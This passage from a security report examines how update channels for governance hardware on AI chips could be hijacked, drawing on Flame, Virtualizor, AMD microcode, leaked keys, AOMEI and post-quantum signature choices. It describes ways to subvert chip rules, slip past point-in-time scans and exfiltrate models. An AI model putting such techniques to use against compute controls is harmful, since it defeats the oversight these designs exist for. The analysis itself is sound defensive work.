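2. They wrote a second certificate, which could sign code, and computed collision blocks that gave both the same MD5 fingerprint.
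3. They hid the unwanted Hydra field, with the rest of the genuine certificate's ending, inside an obsolete field that Windows ignored.
4. They requested the genuine certificate from Microsoft and copied its signature onto the forged one.

Predicting the serial number was difficult. It combined a running count of certificates with the number of milliseconds since Microsoft's server had last started. The attackers could raise the count by requesting more certificates, but their final request had to arrive in the right millisecond. Network delays made that largely a matter of luck, and after each failure the attackers had to compute a new collision. Sotirov estimated that the whole forgery probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as the 2008 demonstration.

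### An update from the next computer

Flame's operators spread it through fake Windows updates without breaking into Microsoft's update servers. Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* explains how an infected computer attacked others on the same local network. The infected computer announced itself as a proxy, a machine that passes on other computers' web traffic. Computers set to find a proxy automatically then sent their Windows Update requests through it, and it replied with a fake update described as a way to display gadgets on the desktop. This small program was signed with the forged certificate, so it ran without any warning and downloaded the rest of Flame.

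Windows Update normally used an encrypted connection, but Flame could force it to use an unencrypted one. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704 update to phased mitigation strategy* (2012) stresses that an attacker still needed both the bad certificate and control of the victim's connection. Kaspersky had seen Flame infect fully updated Windows 7 machines and suspected an undiscovered flaw in Windows.

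### What did the collision cost?

Nobody has found the genuine certificate that Microsoft signed, so Stevens had only half of the collision. He had written a forensic tool that could reconstruct the colliding part of a missing file from its surviving partner. With it, he found that Flame's creators had used a chosen-prefix collision, made with a method that no one had published. In 2012, Stevens said that designing this method had "required world-class cryptanalysis".

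Stevens's later work with Max Fillinger suggests that the attackers' skill was more modest. They estimated that one collision would take about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on a single processor core. About 560 cores could finish it in three days, which they thought was large but not unreasonable even for a university group. The best published method needed only 2^44.55 computations, roughly 27 times fewer. The attackers clearly knew a lot about cryptanalysis, but parts of their method were inefficient, and Fillinger and Stevens saw no sign of superior techniques.

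It isn't clear why the attackers didn't use the method that needed less computation. Stevens and colleagues had released software for it in June 2009, believing that MD5 signatures were already banned, and the forged certificate dates from February 2010. Stevens thought the attackers might have begun developing their own method before that release. Anyone with the expertise could have tried the same attack in the meantime, because six years after the first MD5 collisions Microsoft was still signing with MD5 and Windows was still accepting those signatures.

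### Microsoft's repair

On 3 June 2012, less than a week after Flame's discovery was announced, Microsoft released an update that invalidated the entire hierarchy of licensing certificates, past and present. Blocking only the forged certificate would have left older versions of Windows open to anyone with an ordinary licence certificate. Microsoft also moved the licensing service to a new root that Windows doesn't trust, and stopped issuing licensing certificates that could sign code.

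Microsoft also restricted the Windows Update client to files signed with a new certificate used only for this purpose, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Hardens Windows Update After Flame Attacks*. It delayed this change until most customers had the first fix, so that the two wouldn't interfere. Windows also began checking daily for certificates that Microsoft no longer trusted, a feature announced in Microsoft's *Certificate Trust List update and the June 2012 bulletins* (2012).

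FlexHEG would also have a licensing service, which would sign operating licences far more often than the approvers sign rule updates. It would probably sign them automatically, and the licences would include some information supplied by chip owners. Microsoft's licensing service was in a similar position. The guarantee processor should therefore refuse a rule update signed with a licensing key, even if the signature is genuine.

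K-of-n approval wouldn't protect against a collision. All the approvers sign the same fingerprint, so an attacker who got five of them to approve a harmless update could transfer all five signatures to a malicious update with the same fingerprint. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode uses SHA-256, for which nobody has a practical collision attack.

### The Virtualizor hijack

In August 2026, attackers carried out an interception similar to Flame's across much of the internet, without needing a forged signature. They targeted Virtualizor, a program from Softaculous that web hosts use to manage rented servers.

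Networks on the internet announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and mostly accept these announcements. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* reports that at about 20:57 UTC on 28 August a network began announcing a route to a block of addresses that included Softaculous' update server. The block was smaller than the one in the genuine route, and routers choose the route for the smaller block, so traffic went to the attacker. An analyst quoted by Cimpanu (2026) in *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* noted that the false route passed the security check for such routes because the hijackers had kept the rightful network's name at the end of it.

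The hijack lasted about 33 hours, with an 11-hour gap in the middle. While the false route was spreading, around 72% of a worldwide sample of 368 monitoring points sent their traffic to the attacker. About 12 hours after the first wave began, Softaculous' hosting company, Hetzner, announced the smaller block itself, which stopped the wave within minutes. The second wave started after that announcement disappeared.

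The attacker obtained a valid TLS certificate for the domain name of the server being impersonated. Servers have to present such a certificate on an encrypted connection, which should reveal an impostor. The certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, automatically checks that an applicant controls the domain, but its check followed the hijacked route to the attacker's server. Virtualizor's updater accepted the connection because the certificate was valid.

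The updater didn't check a signature on the package. If Softaculous had signed its updates with a key kept away from its servers, and the updater had required that signature, the attacker could have blocked updates but not replaced them. Softaculous believes only a handful of servers installed the malicious package. It can't list them because their requests went to the attacker's machine and weren't recorded in Softaculous's logs.

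### A processor that used the wrong function

The attackers behind Flame exploited a hash function that had become weak over time. AMD, which makes processors for PCs and data centres, used a hash function that was unsuitable from the start to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD fixes processor faults by releasing microcode patches, and each processor is supposed to load only patches that AMD has signed.

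In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its Zen processors could be made to accept patches that did not come from AMD. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. The processors computed a patch's fingerprint with CMAC, a function that lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. CMAC is not designed to protect against someone who has the key, and that person can construct two different messages with the same fingerprint.

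Every Zen processor had to hold the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would have exposed every other chip that shared it. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With that key, they could write a patch that matched the signature on a genuine one. In a demonstration, they made a processor's random-number instruction always return 4. AMD's private signing key was never stolen, and the signature algorithm was sound.

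AMD's bulletin on the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, says that an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. That makes the flaw much less serious for most users, but it matters more in cloud computing, where some customers rely on the processor to keep their data secret even from the company that runs the machine. AI chips with rules would be in a similar position, because the owner has administrator rights and may want to escape the rules.

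AMD sent a fix to computer manufacturers in December 2024, and Google made the flaw public on 3 February 2025. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It has to take effect before the processor loads any patch, so it comes in start-up firmware that each manufacturer must adapt and release. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of a popular version of Linux, was still explaining this firmware requirement to administrators in April 2026. A machine without the new firmware can't verify patches in the new format. Its operating system can load microcode only up to the last compatible release, from October 2025, so the machine misses later fixes.

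Changing the signature scheme on AI chips could cause the same problem. Any chip that missed the update introducing the new scheme would reject every later update, and would stop working when its operating licence next required a newer version. Owners would have to install that update before any later one, so the approvers would need to keep it available, and keep allowing the old scheme for it, for a long time.

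### Leaked keys

An attacker with the private key doesn't need a flaw in the check. In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, other attackers were signing hacking tools with the stolen certificates. These certificates were for Windows software and didn't let attackers change the firmware on NVIDIA's chips. Microsoft could also block them with an update.

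The leak at MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, was harder to repair. Extortionists stole its files in spring 2023 and published them after MSI apparently refused to pay. The security firm Binarly found keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard makes an Intel processor check the first firmware that runs when the computer starts. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses on the hardware that can be set only once.

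The fuses stop an attacker from substituting another key, but they also stop MSI from replacing a leaked one. A computer with a leaked Boot Guard key will accept firmware signed with that key for as long as the computer works. Some chip designs reduce this problem by holding several keys from the start, with extra fuses that can retire one of them. The spare keys are useful only if the manufacturer keeps them somewhere the thief didn't reach.

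FlexHEG's approvers could remove a stolen key from their list with an update. But something has to check the code that reads the list each time the chip starts, and that check probably depends on a key in fuses or permanent memory. The maker would need to guard that key at least as carefully as the approvers guard theirs. (A later section describes systems in which a rarely used root key can replace the others.)

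Replacing keys is slow even where the hardware allows it. In 2026, Microsoft has been replacing the 2011 certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows PCs. TechCentral.ie reports that modern computers get the new certificate through a monthly Windows update. Machines running unsupported versions of Windows don't get it. Some factory and infrastructure equipment may need manual work, and a fraction of computers need new firmware from their manufacturer first.

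### Quantum computers

Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could work out the private key for either from the public key. An attacker with such a machine wouldn't need to steal any private keys, and k-of-n approval wouldn't stop them, since every chip holds the public keys of all *n* approvers.

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to use quantum-resistant signatures. AI chips take years to design and then stay in use for years, so a chip started now could easily be running in the mid-2030s, well after Moran and colleagues' worst-case date of about 2030.

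An attacker may be able to defeat the signature check without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very common in signatures, are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. This is one experienced engineer's inference, and the discoveries remain unpublished. He thinks RSA might do as a stopgap.

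### Lattices or hashes?

There are two main kinds of replacement. Lattice-based schemes depend on problems such as solving a large set of equations with small errors added:

***b*** = ***As*** + ***e*** (mod *q*)

***A*** and ***b*** are public, ***s*** is secret, and ***e*** contains the errors. Ordinary algebra would give ***s*** if there were no errors, but nobody has an efficient method that works with the errors, even for a quantum computer. ML-DSA, the main lattice-based signature standard in the United States, builds ***A*** from blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern. This makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster but also gives an attacker more structure to exploit. ML-DSA signatures are roughly 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature.

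Hash-based schemes need only a secure hash function. In the simplest scheme, the signer picks 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a file, the signer computes its 256-bit fingerprint and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. A device hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the published list. A forger would have to find numbers that hash to the other published values, which is impractical even for a quantum computer.

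Each set of pairs is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the numbers and let a forger combine numbers from both. Practical schemes join many one-time keys under a single public key. In two of them, LMS and XMSS, the signer must keep a record of the keys already used. Restoring an old backup of that record could lead the signer to reuse a key, which could let an attacker forge signatures. A third scheme, SLH-DSA, needs no record, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes.

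For rule updates, those drawbacks seem tolerable. Approvers might sign only a few times a year, and 50 kilobytes is small compared with a firmware file. A lattice scheme would be more convenient for attestations, because each chip would sign its own, perhaps thousands of times. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), some systems have already started using ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

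AI has recently complicated the comparison. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. According to The Hacker News (2026), attacking one version, HAWK-512, would now take an estimated 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰. That is still impractical, and the attack doesn't extend to lattice schemes in general.

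Anthropic's results of 30 November concern the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. They include a quantum algorithm whose running time, for a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, grows as *n*^*O*(log *n*), far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks, so the result is only weak evidence about its security today.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* in 2026. The panel estimates that the attack on even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. It expects the attack to improve soon and doesn't know whether improvements will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, with the highest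 security level each application can support. It also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly.

Ryan advised organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. This advice came two days before NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent cryptographic research. Anthropic still considers ML-DSA among the strongest schemes available, but *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the results lower the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

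Hash-based signatures look like the better choice for the permanent part of a chip, where a signature scheme is hardest to replace quickly. Every signature scheme depends on a hash function to compute the fingerprint, and a hash-based scheme doesn't rely on a second mathematical problem that someone might solve. Elsewhere, the guarantee processor could require each approver to sign with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. Letting each approver choose one scheme would be much weaker, because if five of the seven chose ML-DSA, an attacker who broke it could forge all five signatures needed for an update.

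## How often are update channels hijacked, and who notices?

The SolarWinds, M.E.Doc, CCleaner, ASUS and Flame attacks are well known because somebody discovered them and published the details. Nobody knows how many other hijacks there have been. A few organisations collect the public cases, which give some idea of who hijacks updates, but not of how likely any particular channel is to be hijacked.

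### What the collections count

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has compiled a dataset of attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the people, code and services that a program depends on before it reaches its user. Its researchers searched news articles, company reports and technical write-ups by hand. Its *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) defines an attack as inserting malicious code into software at one point in this chain to compromise a target elsewhere in it. The dataset also includes disclosures, which are flaws that could have led to such an attack.

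An update counts as hijacked if the attacker compromised an update server or spread malware in some other way through an established update system. A state attacker is any group that a state runs or sponsors. According to the codebook, the attacker entries are often best guesses.

The first version of the dataset, in 2020, had 115 entries, of which 82 were attacks. *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) listed 250, of which 168 were attacks. The shares for hijacked updates come from versions in between. Herr (2021) presented 103 attacks and 36 disclosures, and found that 26% of these incidents targeted software updates. By October 2021 the dataset had 117 attacks, and *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) reported that 25% of attacks hit updates.

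At least 32 of the 117 attacks, or about 27%, were attributed to states. The original report, the Atlantic Council's *Breaking trust*, put the state share at almost a quarter, but that was 27 of 115 entries, some of which were disclosures with no attacker. States carried out about a third of the 82 attacks in that dataset. They were also more likely than other attackers to hijack updates. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* reports that eight of the eleven attacks linked to China used this method.

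The original report uses the category of hijacked updates loosely. It includes a 2012 attack on Adobe, in which intruders used the company's own systems to sign malicious files, but it doesn't mention any of these files reaching customers as an Adobe update. It also includes a 2019 break-in at Avast, although the company found no sign of tampering with its releases. A count of only the channels that delivered malicious code would be somewhat smaller.

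The *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a software industry group, is less useful for counting. It collects examples of different kinds of attack and doesn't try to list every known case, so any share calculated from it would mostly reflect which examples contributors found instructive.

Newer counts concentrate on open-source software. The *Software supply chain report* from Rubrik Zero Labs, a security vendor, found that 50.2% of recent attacks went through npm, the main public code library for JavaScript. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, July 2026) describes growth in attacks of this kind that Google had been tracking. *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that the most far-reaching incidents of 2025 and early 2026 mostly involved code repositories and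 developer tools rather than tampered updates. Attacks on open-source code take less planning and fewer resources.

Hijacked updates may therefore be a shrinking share of the total, but their number isn't necessarily falling. The Notepad++, Virtualizor and cPGuard cases all became public in 2026, as did an attack on the backup program AOMEI Backupper.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The yearly chance that a given channel is hijacked would be roughly

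*r* = *k* / (*d* × *N* × *T*)

where *k* is the number of known hijacks, *d* is the fraction of hijacks that somebody detects and makes public, *N* is the number of update channels, and *T* is the number of years. A quarter of 117 attacks is about 29, collected over about ten years. There are no good figures for *d* or *N*.

If there are 10,000 channels and half of all hijacks become public, the hijack rate is about 0.06% a year. If there are 1,000 channels and one hijack in ten becomes public, the rate is 2.9%, fifty times higher. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but either would be hard to rule out.

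The Atlantic Council describes its dataset as "consistent but not random", treats it as a lower bound, and draws no conclusions about how frequent attacks are. It also expects the dataset to miss many cases in poorer countries, which the security industry watches less closely. The missing cases probably differ from the known ones too, because a hijacked update sent to a dozen people might never be discovered, while an attack like NotPetya was impossible to overlook.

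Even a correct average hijacking rate for update channels would be a poor guide to the risk for AI chips, because attackers choose channels for the access they offer. States would have unusually strong reasons to want control of the chips' rules.

### An attack that lasted minutes

The AOMEI case shows how easily a hijack could stay out of the datasets. AOMEI Technology, a company registered in Hong Kong, makes Backupper, a program that backs up and copies disks on Windows computers. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes how attackers repeatedly altered settings on the company's servers between April and July 2026 and restored the genuine ones after five to ten minutes each time.

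The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) describes two settings files that Backupper regularly fetched. One named a package to download and gave its checksum, a fingerprint for checking that the right file had arrived. The other controlled the program's promotional pop-ups, including what they ran. Backupper didn't check a signature on either file, so the attackers could name their own package, supply the matching checksum, and use the pop-up file to run it. The encrypted connection didn't prevent this, because the altered files came from AOMEI's real servers.

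The package installed a backdoor that could run commands and fetch more code. Its first program then deleted itself. Google confirmed three periods of tampering:

- **28 May:** 05:40 to 05:50 UTC
- **16 July:** 08:33 to 08:39 UTC
- **20 July:** 10:35 to 10:40 UTC

Security software from another company, ManageEngine, recorded the May attack on computers belonging to two unrelated customers in different countries. One customer raised it with ManageEngine on 7 June. By then the malicious installer was gone, and VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, had no record of its fingerprint, so Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram had to reconstruct the attack from the ManageEngine software's log of what had run on the computers (*AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, 2026).

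ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. According to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting and changing its updates on the way to customers (Martin and Greig, 2026, *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*). This was possible, since Flame had spread by interception, but it implied that AOMEI's own servers weren't at fault. AOMEI told Martin and Greig that it had investigated and fixed "some potential vulnerabilities" but had not found the root cause.

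The attackers struck at least twice more after the warning. On 20 July they also used an invisible pop-up to make computers send hashed Windows passwords to their server. This technique could work even where other defences blocked the backdoor. AOMEI found traces of the intruders in its server logs only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of an attack.

Google had never before seen a supply-chain attack with such short periods of tampering. It found that tampering this brief defeated point-in-time checks, in which an investigator or automated scanner examines the files at one moment. Anyone who checked AOMEI's servers before or after an attack saw genuine files. A scanner that checked once a day at a random time would have had about a 1.5% chance of catching at least one of the three confirmed attacks, and one that checked hourly, about a 31% chance. A scanner would have had to check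 every five minutes to be sure of catching all three.

Google and ManageEngine published their findings in mid-October. Google had identified victims in 11 countries but didn't say how many there were. It thought it had probably missed other periods of tampering. On 20 October AOMEI said it had not yet identified or notified infected customers. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* that AOMEI's repairs to its servers didn't remove the backdoor from computers that already had it. ManageEngine had not independently confirmed that the attackers had lost access to AOMEI's systems.

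As with Virtualizor, a proper signature check would have stopped this attack, but only if it covered settings as well as software. A training limit on an AI chip is a setting too, so a guarantee processor has to check the signature on a new limit as carefully as on new firmware.

### Who found the main cases?

Outsiders discovered most of the best-known hijacks, often after the attackers had been at work for months.

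| Case | Stage attacked | Dwell time | Reached | Exploited | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, 2010–2012 | Verification | Up to 27 months, counting from the forged certificate | About 1,000 machines, by all routes | Probably the same machines | Outside researchers |
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Distribution, probably source | At least 74 days | Unknown | More than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, others abroad | NotPetya's damage exposed it |
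| CCleaner, 2017 | Build | About 6 months | 2.27 million machines | 40 machines | Morphisec and Cisco Talos |
| ASUS, 2018 | Signing and distribution | At least 7 months | Estimates from 500,000 to over 1 million machines | Unknown; more than 600 addresses targeted | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Build | Nearly 2 years | About 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies | FireEye, a customer |
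| AOMEI, 2026 | Distribution | About 3 months until AOMEI found traces | Unknown | Unknown; victims in 11 countries | ManageEngine |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Distribution | Less than a day | About 2,950 servers | At least 32 servers | OPSSHIELD, the vendor |

Some of these figures are rough. The estimate for Flame comes from *Deep impact*. For SolarWinds, the Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust* (2021) reports that more than 18,000 organisations received the backdoor, but the company believed the number was lower. Several dwell times are minimums because nobody knows when the break-ins happened.

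Only one of the seven vendors, OPSSHIELD, detected its own hijack. Several of the outside finders were security companies with software running on customers' computers, where the malicious code eventually had to act. Kaspersky again found a hijack this way in 2026, in DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images. From early April, it saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but only a dozen or so machines received further malware, according to its research site, Securelist. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* reports that the vendor's website was still serving the malicious files when Kaspersky published its findings.

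This record probably makes vendors look worse at catching intruders than they are. A vendor that catches an intruder before any malicious update goes out has no hijack to report. In 2019, for example, a Microsoft monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on Avast's network, and Avast held back a planned CCleaner update. Security companies also gain publicity from announcing what they find, while vendors have reasons to keep quiet.

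SolarWinds had about 14 months to stop its attackers before any customer was at risk, and Piriform had about five. During that time, hardly anyone outside the two companies could have noticed the attacks.

Outsiders would have more trouble detecting a hijacked update on AI chips. A customer can't install antivirus software inside a guarantee processor, and the enclosure is designed to keep people out. Security companies could still read the firmware if the approvers published it, but they would be far less likely to see a malicious rule in operation. The approvers would therefore have to do more of the detection themselves.

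### Is AI making hijacks more common?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

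The report covers attacks in general, so it isn't evidence that hijacks of update channels have increased. But it suggests that small vendors with weak defences are in more danger, because attackers can now search many companies for known weaknesses with little effort. OPSSHIELD's explanation for the speed of the cPGuard attack also suggests this. In 2021, CISA judged that hijacking an update channel usually takes strong skill and long commitment, but that may no longer be true for vendors like these.

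The trend is harder to interpret for a channel that needs signatures from five of seven approvers. The Centre's advice about good practice is reassuring only if at least three of the seven follow it, because an attacker can try all seven and needs to compromise only five. Cheaper and more persistent attacks would make it easier to keep trying for years. The few attacks that good practice wouldn't prevent also matter more here, because a state that wanted to change the rules on its rivals' chips would probably be willing to pay for one.

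## What could an attacker do with control of an AI chip's rules?

A state behind such an attack would gain the powers of the guarantee processor, which are broad in flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to see the AI chip's data and instructions, control the chip's use, keep accurate time and run general-purpose programs, since nobody yet knows what future rules will need. The processor also holds the key that signs the chip's attestations. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state might try to build a backdoor into the system to sabotage other countries' chips. The chips could fail openly, on a signal or a timer, or make subtle errors that slow a rival's research.

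No such system is in use, so the harms below come from reasoning about the design.

| Harm | Power it needs | Could hardware that can only attest do it? | Can the victim undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chips | Blocking data and instructions | No | Usually, with a new licence or update |
| Slowing chips | Delaying data or limiting its flow | No | Yes, once someone notices |
| Corrupting results | Changing data on its way in or out | No | Only by repeating the work |
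| Leaking data | Reading data, and a way to send it out | Yes, if it can read the data | No |
| Forging attestations | Using the chip's attestation key | Yes | Partly; others may already have acted on them |
| Lifting the rules for one party | Changing or removing an enforced rule | No, but forged attestations could hide a violation | Only for the future |

### Chips that only attest

In flexHEG, the same hardware can attest or enforce, depending on its firmware, so a malicious update could add a blocking rule to chips that had never had one. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips set up only to attest would give states no new coercive power, which is right about the intended use but may not hold after a hijack. The table's third column therefore applies only to hardware that physically can't block or change anything.

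Engineers could build hardware like that. A passive device could read the chip's memory without sitting on the path that data takes to the chip. The existing prototype measures only power use, so it would have very little to leak. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner may find it easier to fake readings taken away from the main data path, which is one reason they favour putting the guarantee processor on that path. A processor in that position can also stop the chip.

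A malicious update would probably also spread more slowly among attestation-only chips, whose owners can put off installing it, than among chips whose licences required it.

### Stopping and slowing

An attacker could stop chips with a rule that blocked all computation, but a narrower rule might do almost as much damage. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processors set up the encrypted links between chips. If a rule blocked those links, each chip would still work on its own, but nobody could train a large model on them.

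Location restrictions would add another weak point. Chips under such a rule depend on replies from trusted servers, and Petrie and colleagues note that whoever controls the servers could shut down a particular chip by not replying to it. An attacker who took over the servers could do the same without any approver's signing key. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous and having chips accept servers run by several states.

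Slowing chips is harder to notice than stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes circuits that would slow selected AI workloads by adjusting four aspects of how a chip uses its memory. The circuits are a safeguard against dangerous AI, so the design prevents any software from bypassing them. If rule updates controlled the settings, a hijacker could slow only one kind of work, and the owner could not override the slowdown.

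### Corrupting results

An attacker who controlled a guarantee processor on the data path could also change the data passing through it. Petrie and Aarne compare this sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If the changes made a model train badly, its engineers would probably suspect their own code or data first.

Large training runs are also interrupted often enough to hide sabotage. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. A few extra failures a day might go unnoticed for weeks.

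Aarne and Petrie suggest a defence for rival blocs that don't trust each other's hardware. All data would pass through two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. One corrupt processor could stop the chip but couldn't quietly falsify its results. If both processors installed the same malicious update, their outputs would match, so the defence would help against such an update only if the two ran separately written firmware.

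### Leaking data and forging attestations

The number of chips an attacker would need to compromise varies a lot between harms. Breaking a limit on training would take thousands, whereas Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device could be enough to steal a valuable model. An attacker who wanted a model might therefore send a malicious update to very few chips.

An attacker would still have to get the stolen data out of the data centre, which may have no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different kind of licensing, in which thousands of small circuits spread across each chip would all need regular permission to keep working. Requesting that permission would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which Petrie thinks may worry the operators of isolated data centres.

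Stealing a whole model this way would be very slow. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which would fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Even if 100,000 chips each sent out 10 kilobytes a day, the transfer would take almost two years. But an encryption key would fit easily into one message. One-way links would stop leaks through licence deliveries, but a chip has to send data out to attest, so some outward route has to stay open.

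A leak is permanent, because nobody can ensure that a thief deletes every copy of a model. This also applies to leaks that happen because a malicious rule removed a restriction on where a model may be sent. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which chips would ensure that a powerful model runs only on approved devices and with its safeguards in place. The approvers could restore that rule within a day of a hijack, but by then the model might have been copied to unapproved devices.

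Forged attestations could hide a forbidden training run or make an innocent owner look guilty. Aarne and Petrie expect that if one state breaks an agreement based on attestation, the others will retaliate, probably by abandoning their own commitments. False evidence of a violation could therefore destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. On-site inspection might clear the accused state, but possibly not before its rivals had reacted.

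### Freeing one side from the rules

The attacker might prefer to leave everyone else's chips alone and quietly free its own. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to work out when an agreement on AI would hold. Each state values the agreement at 1, winning a race for AI dominance at *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins a race that doesn't, neither state gains by breaking it as long as

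*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *p* is below about 0.74. According to the paper, *p* might be close to 0.5 if states detected violations quickly, because the other side could start racing almost at once.

A successful hijack would raise *p*. The state behind it could build up a lead while its rival's chips kept obeying the rules, and the rival would need time to free its own chips even after discovering the attack. Aarne and Petrie also consider an approver who escapes the rules and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else, so that the other chips lock down when their current version expires. An attacker who could do both might push *p* close to 1. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is crude, and its result depends heavily on *W*. At *W* = 2 and the same risk of catastrophe, *p* would have to stay below about 0.56.

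### When does a lock-down become permanent?

A new licence or a corrected update can end a lock-down if the guarantee processor still accepts genuine ones. The attackers could prevent this recovery by installing their own list of approvers or by destroying signing keys.

Suppose a rule update needs five signatures from seven approvers, and someone destroys three of the keys. The other four approvers can't approve any update, including one that would replace the lost keys. If a majority is enough to extend the current version, those four could keep the chips running indefinitely, but they could never change the rules or fix a flaw. If every approver has to sign, losing one key blocks all updates.

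Petrie's off-switch has a similar weakness. The chips' circuits contain fixed public keys, so destroying every copy of the matching private keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes the keys harder to destroy but gives thieves another copy to steal, so the backups need strong physical protection in addition to encryption.

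### Could an update trigger self-destruction?

Petrie and Aarne list three ways a chip could destroy itself if someone tampers with it. Besides the capacitors described earlier, they suggest antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent. Thousands or millions of them across the chip could leave it unusable. The third and most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn through critical parts.

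If an update could set off any of these, a hijacker could ruin every chip that installed it. Petrie and colleagues want the self-destruct mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, which would prevent this, but complete separation could be difficult to achieve. Some of the proposed sensors measure temperature and voltage, which also depend on the chip's workload, so designers would have to make sure that no workload could set off a false alarm. It would be safest to give the tamper system no updatable code, but then nobody could send a fix if it turned out to go off by accident.

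Early versions may be riskier. Petrie and colleagues imagine a makeshift design in which a system that detects a break-in wipes its memory, and perhaps also its start-up code so that it can't restart. If updatable firmware controlled the wiping, a malicious update could probably trigger it without a break-in.

### Devices disabled by remote command

Attackers have already disabled large numbers of devices that had no self-destruct mechanism. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into a network that managed satellite modems for the American company Viasat. Early the next morning, they used it to send ordinary management commands that overwrote important data in the modems' memory. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes large numbers of modems across Europe disconnecting from the network over about 45 minutes.

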